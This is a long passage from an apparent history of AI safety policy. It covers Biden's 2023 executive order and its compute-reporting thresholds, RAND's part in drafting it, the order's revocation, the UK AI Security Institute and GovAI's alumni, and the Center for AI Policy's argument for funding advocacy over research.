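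Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department chose its own technical criteria, the reporting duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, meaning individual calculations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a threshold a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size;
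- any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal links and a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the total is

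$$20{,}000 \times (989 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 6.2 \times 10^{25}$$

The company would be at 62% of the threshold and would cross it after about 146 days. Its cluster would be a fifth of the reportable size of roughly 100,000 H100s. A cluster of the reportable size would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 11.6 days at its full theoretical speed.

The order also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines for "red-teaming", in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Companies would then report results based on those guidelines. Until then, they had to report any tests they had done for four dangers, including self-replication and help with biological weapons.

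In June 2024 Buchanan told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that the order held companies accountable for "actually doing the safety tests". The order's text is weaker. It required companies to report their tests but did not plainly require them to run any. The July commitments partly filled this gap, because a company that had promised to test its models would have had to explain to Commerce why it had no results.

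### Where the thresholds came from

The idea of using computing power as a warning sign was several years old. In 2020 Dario Amodei and colleagues, who later founded Anthropic, published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how AI models improve as developers use more computing power. That summer Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that governments should focus less on data and more on computing power. In late 2025 he recalled in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he, Chhabra, Khan, McGuire and a fifth colleague were already convinced of this when they arrived at the White House in 2021, and that they spent that year and the next getting the chip controls adopted.

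Computing power is a convenient trigger for regulation because a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a crude trigger, because developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations as algorithms improve, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to update the criteria regularly.

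Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, made the public proposal that most closely matched the order's main threshold. He had followed Matheny through the intelligence agencies' research arm and the White House. On 19 September 2023, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) suggested to a Senate subcommittee that special rules begin at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which he described as several times more than any existing AI system had needed.

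| Subject | Matheny, April 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | The order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Report those above 1,000 AI chips | Report those above 10,000 advanced AI chips | Report those of about 100,000 H100s or more |
| Training runs | Report those above 10<sup>27</sup> "bit operations" | Require security measures above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Report those above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
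| Biological models | No separate threshold | No separate threshold | Report those above 10<sup>23</sup> operations |
| Safety | Invest in ways to evaluate systems before release | Require independent assessment, and possibly hold back unsafe models | Report the company's own test results |

Matheny's figure for training runs, 10<sup>27</sup> bit operations, is closer to the order's than it looks if "bit operations" means the number of operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, as in Commerce's chip formula. His figure would then equal about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on 16-bit numbers.

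Matheny's April testimony is better evidence of RAND's influence than Alstott's, although its numbers are further from the order's. Matheny proposed both the reports and the legal authority for them six months before the order, and three months before the White House announced that one was coming. By September officials were already drafting the order, so Alstott may have been describing a number he knew was under discussion. The order also differed from both men's proposals. Its cluster threshold was about a hundred times higher than Matheny's and ten times higher than Alstott's, and it set a lower threshold for biological models, which neither man had proposed.

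### Politico's report and RAND's reply

In December 2023, Bordelon, who had investigated the Horizon fellowships two months earlier, reported in Politico that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the article in a hostile letter to Matheny in September 2024. According to Cruz's summary, Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. Cruz added that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order.

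A RAND spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. RAND also said that it exists to do research and share it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). It later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order.

These accounts could both be true if RAND staff sent text that White House lawyers then rewrote. How much of RAND's wording reached the final version matters more, but nobody has published the drafts that would show this. Even so, the evidence of outside influence is stronger here than for the chip controls, because RAND confirmed that it had contributed.

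Cruz overstated the match when he wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent experts to assess the most powerful models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and thought unsafe models could be held back. The order's reporting rules include no power to hold models back. He also wanted developers to maintain adequate security, but the order required them to describe whatever security they had.

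Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023, in two gifts that Matheny could spend as he chose. The first, $5.5 million in April, paid for technology policy training and a research fund. The second was $10.5 million in October, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists further training, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and more research among its uses. Neither description mentions the order, and the October gift came too late to pay for much of the drafting. But Open Philanthropy gave the money because it trusted Matheny's judgment about what policymakers needed, and help with an executive order, which tax law does not count as lobbying, is a natural result of such a gift.

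Critics also pointed to Matheny's other positions. He sat on Horizon's board and was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, one of the companies the order covered. Cruz argued that the order protected powerful, established AI companies. That claim is hard to reconcile with the order's reporting threshold, which was above every existing model, so at first only the richest developers would have anything to report. The conflict of interest was still real, and RAND would have looked better if it had announced its part in the drafting before a reporter did.

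The House science committee worried about NIST too, and in December 2023 it wrote to the agency about how research from groups like RAND might influence its work on AI safety, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023).

### What the government carried out

Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would report every quarter on large models and clusters, including any they planned for the next six months, and would have 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The government would keep the answers confidential.

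Critics doubted that the Defense Production Act allowed this. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that the act is meant to boost production and stockpiling of physical goods, and that Biden had stretched it to cover disclosures about software. Commerce replied in effect that military aircraft and cyber defences increasingly rely on AI models, so the government needs to know whether the models are available and safe. It also had a decent textual argument, since the act lets the president collect information for studies of defence industries. That argument would not easily justify blocking a model's release, which may be one reason the order required only reports.

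NIST's tasks led to the US AI Safety Institute, a small testing body inside the agency. Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House official whom Buchanan called a key partner in the order. It hired Paul Christiano, who had helped invent the method of training AI models from human feedback. Buchanan said in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that by December 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntarily giving the institute access to models before release. He also said the administration had completed every task in the order on time. He later estimated that the administration had hired more than a thousand people to work on AI across the government in 2023 and 2024.

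That is an impressive administrative record, but it shows only that agencies carried out the order. The companies' reports are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any report changed an official's decision or made a company more careful.

### The revocation

Public comment on the quarterly reporting rule closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Donald Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order, and he revoked it along with many others on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Days later he signed another order directing officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.

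Buchanan had not expected such a clean break. In December he had predicted "far more continuity than not", because most of the ideas in Biden's AI policy were not particularly partisan. He may have been right about the ideas, but the order had become a partisan symbol. In his letter, Cruz presented it as an attempt to control speech and barely discussed biological weapons or loss of control. Asya Bergal had feared that policy work could turn an important issue into a partisan one. Her fear seems better founded here than in the 2022 dispute over the Long-Term Future Fund, although Republicans might have attacked any large Biden initiative on AI.

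Only Congress could have protected the reporting rules, and it passed no law to do so. In an April 2024 paper, RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress consider something more permanent. Unlike the chip controls, reports on safety tests did not have defenders in both parties in Congress, and neither RAND nor the White House staff were in a position to organise any.

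The testing body survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its remit to voluntary agreements with companies, tests for national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assessments of foreign AI systems. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations also reappeared in state laws. Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025).

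### Testing returns in 2026

By May 2026 the White House was preparing to vet the most powerful new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change to models that could find security flaws extraordinarily fast, especially Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only once they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". The renamed centre was a candidate to review the models, according to The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026).

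The order that Trump signed on 2 June was milder. It has the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" and set up a way for developers to submit them voluntarily, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, reports that the agency and the Treasury had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' abilities. Testing what a model can do is a better guide to danger than computing power, which Biden's order relied on, but Biden's order made reporting compulsory.

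The people who had prepared probably deserve little credit for this return. Officials changed course because of what the new models could do, and they gave the main role to an intelligence agency rather than to the body that Biden's order had produced. The earlier work probably made the change easier, since the leading companies had already let government experts test their models before release. But the officials drafting Trump's order put off deciding what to do if a model proved dangerous, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026). Alstott had proposed an answer in September 2023, but Biden's order left it out.

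## Oxford's governance centre and the UK's AI safety institute

Two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. That month it also founded an institute to test advanced AI models. Biden's order is no longer in force, but the institute has kept working through a change of governing party and two new prime ministers. Some of the people who built it had previously been at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research group that Allan Dafoe led at Oxford.

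### From Yale to Oxford to London

The group began at Yale in 2016, according to GovAI's job advert *Head of US Policy*, and by 2018 it was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ben Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, recalls in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the most impressive AI systems of the time were "more or less toys".

In 2018 Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which listed questions that might be pivotal and pointed newcomers to existing work on them. He sorted the questions into three groups. The first, the technical landscape, covered what AI might be able to do, how soon, and what developers would need to build it. The second, AI politics, covered how governments, companies and researchers would behave, and whether they would race. The third, ideal governance, covered what institutions people would want if they managed to cooperate. Dafoe answered few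 of the questions and promoted no particular law, which suited funders who didn't yet know which laws would help.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021. It was legally part of Effective Ventures, a charity that houses effective altruism projects, until it became independent in 2024. Leaving looks wise in hindsight, because Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024 after a long freeze on its hiring and fundraising.

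GovAI has grown quickly since then. It spent $3.9 million in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023*, and $11.9 million in 2025. Its staff rose from 25 to 40 over roughly the same period. Open Philanthropy has been its largest funder. In 2025 GovAI moved its main office to London and ran its first fellowship in Washington.

Its researchers work on company safety policies, regulation, the economics of AI and specific threats. In one 2025 report Luca Righetti tried to turn the results of AI tests into an estimate of risk. He supposed that AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, or 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average toll per epidemic of

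$$\frac{12{,}000}{0.01 - 0.0015} \approx 1.4 \text{ million deaths}$$

The experts and forecasters who reviewed the report reached similar central estimates, but with a lot of uncertainty. Officials who receive a test result need estimates like these to decide how worried to be.

### The fellowships and where people went

GovAI's main training programme is a three-month fellowship in which newcomers do a supervised research project and meet people in the field. It took 12 fellows in 2022, 24 in 2023 and about 80 in 2025 (the 2025 report gives both 74 and 81). Applications grew more than a hundredfold in three years, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024*, and reached 18,000 in 2025, so fewer than one applicant in 200 got a place. Many applicants were surely unsuitable, but the field, which Muehlhauser had described as short of people in 2021, was by 2025 also short of training places.

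A year after the fellowship, about 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance. The rest are mostly in graduate school, temporary roles or other fields, including technical AI safety. The 60% figure uses a stricter measure than the Horizon Institute's 90%, but many of GovAI's alumni, like Horizon's, might have found such jobs anyway. GovAI does not publish how many went to companies and how many to governments.

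It does name some of them, and Dafoe named others in an interview with 80,000 Hours:

- Dafoe himself joined DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, where he directs frontier safety and governance.
- Jade Leung, who worked closely with him at GovAI, ran a team at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the UK institute.
- Anne le Roux and Emma Bluemke, who had built much of GovAI's organisation, went to Anthropic, le Roux as chief of staff to its president.
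- Lennart Heim arrived as a fellow with limited experience, became a leading researcher on computing power within about two years, and left for RAND.
- Markus Anderljung worked on secondment in the UK Cabinet Office in 2022, then returned to head GovAI's policy work. He later helped to draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Joining the companies

GovAI trains people to help governments and companies make decisions about AI, and several of its most senior people have gone to work for the companies that governments may need to restrain. In the interview, Dafoe defended his own move to DeepMind. He had been informally advising its founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and thought he could advise them better from inside, where he would understand their decisions and could reach more of the people making them. He also argued that in a crisis much depends on the ideas and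 character of a few individuals. He thought highly of Hassabis and Legg's wisdom and concern about safety, so he wanted to strengthen their position as well as advise them.

In 2020 Dafoe had applied this theory to heads of state, and here he applied it to a company. His team's work did lead to Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for managing extreme risks, but the company wrote that policy for itself and can rewrite it. Dafoe was also judging his own employers, and his academic work gives a reason for doubt. He has argued that military and economic competition pushes groups to adopt technologies they might otherwise refuse, and that people who resist such pressure often meet equally strong resistance. A safety adviser at a company with several close rivals faces the same kind of pressure.

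The moves also made it harder to tell who was independent. Dafoe was still GovAI's president in 2024, while working at DeepMind. A 2023 paper on regulating the most advanced models had authors from GovAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, among others. It discussed licensing and giving supervisors enforcement powers, which an industry front would be unlikely to do. But licensing was also the kind of rule Raji thought would entrench the biggest companies, and readers could not easily tell whether the company authors had softened anything.

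Leung brought experience from OpenAI that few civil servants had. Muehlhauser had recommended this combination of AI company experience and government work in 2021.

### Britain changes its mind in 2023

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI that treated existential risk as very unlikely and barely discussed it. In April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to build "God-like AI". In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, at Downing Street. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) opens with that meeting. By June Hogarth was chairing a government taskforce with £100 million to spend. Ministers had originally intended it to build British AI capability, but under Hogarth it concentrated on safety, and in September it became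 the Frontier AI Taskforce.

None of the people who made the main decisions had come from GovAI or a similar body. Sunak took up the subject himself, and Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* calls the summit "a big play by the prime minister". Hogarth had invested in several AI companies, including Anthropic. Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit for Sunak, chaired ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. But in June Clifford told an effective altruism conference in London that people who cared about AI safety should look for ways to join the government or be seconded to it.

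Several people from the groups that had been preparing did work on the British effort:

- GovAI seconded staff to the science department, which was responsible for AI, and wrote memos for officials.
- Ben Clifford, a visiting scholar at GovAI, worked with the government on both the summit and the institute. He also managed the first international scientific report on AI safety, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired.
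- Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, arranged to spend one day a week at the science department before the summit. Former civil servants had founded the centre, a London think tank on extreme risks, and its main funder was a fund set up by Jaan Tallinn.
- David Krueger, a Cambridge professor with a $1 million Open Philanthropy grant, joined the taskforce as a researcher. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of his doctoral students, had been advising the science department since April.
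- Leung "played a leading role in establishing" the institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

GovAI described 2023 as "the moment we had spent years preparing for". It published an essay on what the UK's AI safety summit should try to achieve and spoke at the summit. Delegates from 28 countries, including China, came to Bletchley, as did Vice President Kamala Harris, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk. Sunak said the agreements there would "tip the balance in favor of humanity", as Kinnard (2023) reported for the Associated Press. Cuéllar (2023) was more measured, writing in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that the British had not come close to solving every problem but had achieved a major diplomatic breakthrough.

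Sunak would probably have held some kind of summit without any of these people. ChatGPT had brought AI to prime ministers' attention, and the company heads could reach him directly. The prepared groups more likely affected what happened next. The government suddenly needed people who knew which dangerous abilities to test AI models for, and in 2023 there were very few. Without them, the institute might have started later or gone back to the taskforce's original purpose of building British AI.

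Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, was modest about the groups' influence. Think tanks had been petitioning the government about existential risks for years, he told Politico, and "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it." He thought the world had simply got worse. Even insiders had not foreseen the opportunity. Only a year before the summit, weeatquince had seen little hope of reducing the risk through British AI policy.

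### Politico's criticism

Belfield was answering questions for Laurie Clarke's September 2023 article in Politico, published a month before its investigation of the Horizon fellowships. Clarke traced links between effective altruism and the British effort. Three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations had funding from donors in the movement. One, the Center for AI Safety, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

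Her sources made two main complaints. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, shared Raji's worry that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. She also objected that the taskforce listened to industry more than to the people AI affects. Others feared regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Andrea Miotti, who worked at an AI safety company, thought effective altruists had become "very subservient" to the AI companies. Luke Kemp, an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had reservations about existential-risk groups seconding staff to government, saying that people with such deep connections to the bodies they were trying to regulate could not be trusted to be objective.

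The government replied that it had consulted widely and denied that its policy was narrow. Whittlestone said she shared the worry about companies dominating the debate and had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that people in the movement had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of its grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections.

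Those replies deal fairly well with the idea that the movement was working for the companies, but they do less to answer Aitken. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, later cited Clarke's article in arguing that existential risk had often drawn attention away from the harms companies were already causing. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Other public bodies in Britain deal with discrimination and privacy, but the new money and the prime minister's attention went to the dangers that Aitken thought speculative.

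### What the institute has done

The institute is part of the science department and calls itself the first state-backed organisation of its kind. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding, and by the end of that year it had tested more than 30 models. Its staff look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for ways around a model's safeguards. They often test a model before its release so that the developer can fix the problems they find.

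*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. In 2026 the institute was the only organisation outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Both sources are sympathetic to the institute, since Cavanaugh was a GovAI fellow that summer, but the early access is good evidence that Anthropic took the institute seriously.

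Some of the AI Security Institute's work is useful even without early access. The institute compared the hacking abilities of open models, which anyone can download, with those of the best closed models. Recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, while for most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use this gap to estimate how long it has to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone.

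The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and would need legislation to get it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Access resumed after 17 days, but a foreign government had been able to stop the institute's most important work with a request.

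### Why it outlived a change of government

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and its priority for AI was economic growth. In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2025) describe the new government's early rhetoric on AI as "a peculiar mix of bullish and deferential". The institute had been Sunak's personal project and could easily have lost its funding, but ministers kept it. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and gave more prominence to crime and national security. In October 2026 another Labour government promised it an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

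Politics explains this better than the institute's legal form does. No statute protects the institute, and a minister could close it about as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. But Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, whereas Labour had no objection to the institute and had promised in its manifesto to go further, with binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. The institute was also useful to ministers with quite different aims. It gave them early warning of new hacking tools, and it gave much larger countries a reason to include Britain in discussions about AI.

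Some of the same people also stayed. Leung became the prime minister's adviser on AI under Labour while remaining the institute's chief technology officer, and became its part-time vice-chair only in autumn 2026. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, is now one of its two directors. The equivalent White House staff left with the president who had appointed them.

The contrast with the United States is smaller than it first appears, however. The American testing body also survived a change of government, with a new name and more emphasis on security. Trump abolished the duty to report, but Britain had never imposed one, and Labour had still not introduced its binding rules by November 2026. The British institute may have lasted partly because it asked companies only for what they were willing to give.

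The AI Security Institute has at least kept the original worry in front of ministers. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). According to The Straits Times, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The same day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, a principle he wanted other nations to adopt (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He hoped for a deal among the G20 countries in 2027.

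## The Center for AI Policy and the argument for moving money to advocacy

In June 2023 four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) to lobby Congress. As a 501(c)(4), it could lobby without limit. CAIP wanted a law requiring outside checks on American developers, whereas Britain's institute could test an AI model only if the company agreed. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* (2023), the founders wrote that they were being explicit with policymakers about the risk of human extinction. Two years later CAIP ran out of money, and its director blamed the funders for spending too much on research and too little on politics.

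### Two years of lobbying Congress

CAIP's first funding came from private donors and the Lightspeed Grants programme. Its first chief executive, Thomas Larsen, left in spring 2024. Jason Green-Lowe, who had joined as legislative director, went on to run the organisation. He was a lawyer who had worked on product safety cases and had been an effective altruist for 15 years. In a May 2025 appeal for donations, he described CAIP's work in unusual detail.

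Much of the original team quit soon after the first professional hires. CAIP averaged about six people and did not reach its full size of ten until January 2025. By the end it had three government relations staff, each with at least a decade of Capitol Hill experience, and needed about $1.6 million a year, more than 90% of it for staff.

Its main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which it published in April 2024. The bill applied to the most advanced general-purpose AI systems and the largest data centres:

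- Developers would need a private audit of each new system, and a small government office could block a release if the audit did not satisfy it.
- Developers and their business partners would share liability for a catastrophe, and groups of people with at least $1 billion in damages could sue.
- The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and know who their customers were, and wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more AI chips in a quarter.
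- The government could act at once against an AI system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

The bill's power to block a release was similar to one that Jeff Alstott of RAND had suggested in 2023 and that Biden's order had left out. In April 2025 CAIP revised the bill to rely more on private auditors and less on regulators, hoping to attract Republicans. Green-Lowe thought a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence research would probably work better than audits, but when CAIP raised a ban or a pause with congressional staff, it got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting".

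CAIP counted 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events and 46 appearances in the mainstream press. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. This can only be true if there were fairly few such people, because 406 meetings over 23 months is about 53 a quarter, and Congress has 535 members. He later put CAIP's cost to its donors at about $2 million, or roughly $5,000 a meeting if the whole cost is assigned to the meetings.

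The results he claimed were modest. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, such as an edit giving a safety office more power, but none of those bills passed. He would not name the offices because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check this claim. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only organisation listed as endorsing one of them, the Nucleic Acid Screening Act. That bill would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check who is buying it. CAIP also endorsed two candidates for Congress. One, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their safety promises, in language that partly echoed CAIP's questionnaire.

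Green-Lowe also credited CAIP with turning press coverage of AI safety from suspicion to "earnest support". It is hard to believe that such a small group did this, and the Washington Examiner was attacking the Horizon fellowships within months.

He did not expect to pass the bill soon. Like the funders, he was preparing for a policy window, but he wanted a finished bill and relationships in Congress to be ready when it opened. He believed the field had already wasted one in spring 2023, when, he wrote, Congress was alarmed about AI but the movement had no specific proposal ready and no advocates in place to promote one. He was too harsh about the lack of proposals, since Matheny gave the Senate specific ones that April, and some of them resemble parts of Biden's order. His complaint is more accurate about the work in Congress, where nobody turned those proposals into a bill with sponsors.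 Trump was able to revoke the order in a day.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe made the wider case in seven posts, collected as *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). He argued that advocates do the central work in AI governance, because companies have strong incentives to release dangerous systems and only political pressure will change those incentives. In his view, researchers help by making advocates more effective. He wrote that a building site with 1,000 workers can use a full-time surveyor, but two people building a house should both pick up hammers.

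He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance:

$$\frac{202.5}{55.75} \approx 3.6$$

He got these figures by going through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, sorting people by job title and splitting managers' time between the two groups. He left out technical researchers, most professors, government employees, organisations that recruit or train people, and researchers based in Britain. He did not publish the list, because some organisations prefer to keep a low profile, but he offered to show it to people with specific questions.

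Green-Lowe's ratio of researchers to advocates stays fairly similar under different assumptions. He excluded CAIP's ten staff because they were about to lose their jobs, and counting them as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. He also left out the 22 people at Epoch AI, and counting them as researchers raises it to 4.0. Some researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that all researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals, which lowers the ratio to about 2.8.

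The larger problem is that the count leaves out government staff and training programmes, so it misses most of what they do to get ideas into bills. A Horizon fellow in a senator's office may do more of this than a lobbyist who visits once a quarter. The figures show that the field had few advocates, but not that its ideas had no other way of reaching lawmakers.

They also don't show what the right ratio would be. Green-Lowe suggested thinking of the field's influence as the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If quality rises in proportion to the number of researchers, and power in proportion to the number of advocates, the best split of his 258 people is half and half, and it would beat the actual split by

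$$\frac{129 \times 129}{202.5 \times 55.75} \approx 1.47$$

or 47%. This supports moving people into advocacy, though it stops at equal numbers, and he wanted more advocates than researchers. He could reply that old papers remain useful after their authors change jobs, so the field can live off its existing research for a while.

He had some evidence that it could. One post lists 11 "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but nobody had drafted in detail or taken to Congress. He also reported that in December 2024 he met with at least five offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, which he could tell them without any new research.

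A former CAIP staff member tried to measure the imbalance in funding. In public records, less than 2% of AI safety grants appeared to go to direct advocacy, but funders do not report everything, so the final guess was 2.5%, or about $20 million a year. That percentage looks worse than Green-Lowe's ratio partly because the total includes technical research. The two estimates also do not match closely, since 56 advocates at CAIP's cost of $160,000 each would need only $9 million.

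### Three reasons to wait

Green-Lowe also answered people who agreed that the field would eventually need advocates but wanted to wait. He addressed three of their reasons: nobody was sure which policies would help, the field had not learned how to lobby, and it had too few senior political people.

On the policies, he argued that the doubts Muehlhauser had described in 2021 were out of date. Requiring a company to get a second opinion before it releases a billion-dollar model is very likely to be better than requiring nothing. He put the cost of strict rules at about $1 billion a year for the industry and $60 million for the government. A 0.1% chance of saving a billion people, valuing each life at a conservative $1 million, would be worth

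$$0.001 \times 10^{9} \times \$10^{6} = \$1 \text{ trillion}$$

The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the possibility of doing harm. An equal chance of causing a disaster of that size would cancel the whole benefit, and the funders had been cautious because they were unsure whether advocacy would help or harm. Green-Lowe did address the usual ways a law might backfire. He thought companies were bluffing when they threatened to move abroad, and that an audit costing perhaps $1 million would not drive out a firm that could spend $1 billion on computing. He also argued that security rules would slow the flow of American technology to China by more than audits would slow American companies. These answers are reasonable, and they support his case better than the trillion-dollar figure does.

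Green-Lowe wrote that people learn to lobby by lobbying. He thought that about four hours of training would teach most advocates to avoid partisan language, and that basic courtesy would prevent most of the other damage. He also argued that waiting would not help a bill escape the industry's notice, because Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them. A commenter who worked in government relations thought this figure misleading because outside lobbyists have many clients and often little commitment to any of them. Several lobbyists from one firm, the commenter added, had represented both OpenAI and an AI safety group in 2024. Green-Lowe replied that he meant only that 299 people would not all overlook a bill.

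He was less convincing when he claimed that introducing a bill early does no harm because opponents will appear whenever a bill does. A bill that fails publicly can persuade other lawmakers that the subject is hopeless. But the opposition was growing anyway. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen described a "new and well-financed opposition" to many AI safety efforts, and if opponents gain strength faster than advocates do, every year of waiting makes a bill harder to pass.

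He proposed spending money to recruit senior people. Headhunters charge about 20% of a new employee's salary, he wrote, and donors could attract experienced lobbyists with families and mortgages by promising several years of funding. CAIP's own hiring is the best evidence against his argument. It took a year to hire its ten people, and when it offered lower salaries, the candidates had what he called "serious and obvious problems". According to the former staff member, several people thought CAIP's worst mistake was hiring too fast, which left people in jobs that did not suit them and the team short of technical skills. More money might have solved part of this, but CAIP's experience also suggests that good advocates who understood AI were scarce, as the people who wanted to wait had said.

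A reader objected that AI companies already want safe products, so funding technical research that they will adopt may be a better use of money than trying to outspend an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Green-Lowe replied that he had nothing against technical research and was comparing advocacy only with governance research. The reader then agreed with him.

### What the funders said after 2023

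By the time CAIP opened, Muehlhauser had moved some way towards its position. His *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), published in April, set out goals that he thought would probably improve the odds of a good outcome. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) reprinted the list, which began with export controls on the most capable AI models, such as those trained with as much computing power as $1 billion could buy. The list also included security features built into advanced chips, strict safety testing and information security, mandatory reports of AI incidents, clearer liability for developers, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. Muehlhauser stressed that these were his own views, not Open Philanthropy's. He thought the United States generally over-regulates, but that in this case "ambitious and thoughtful regulation is warranted".

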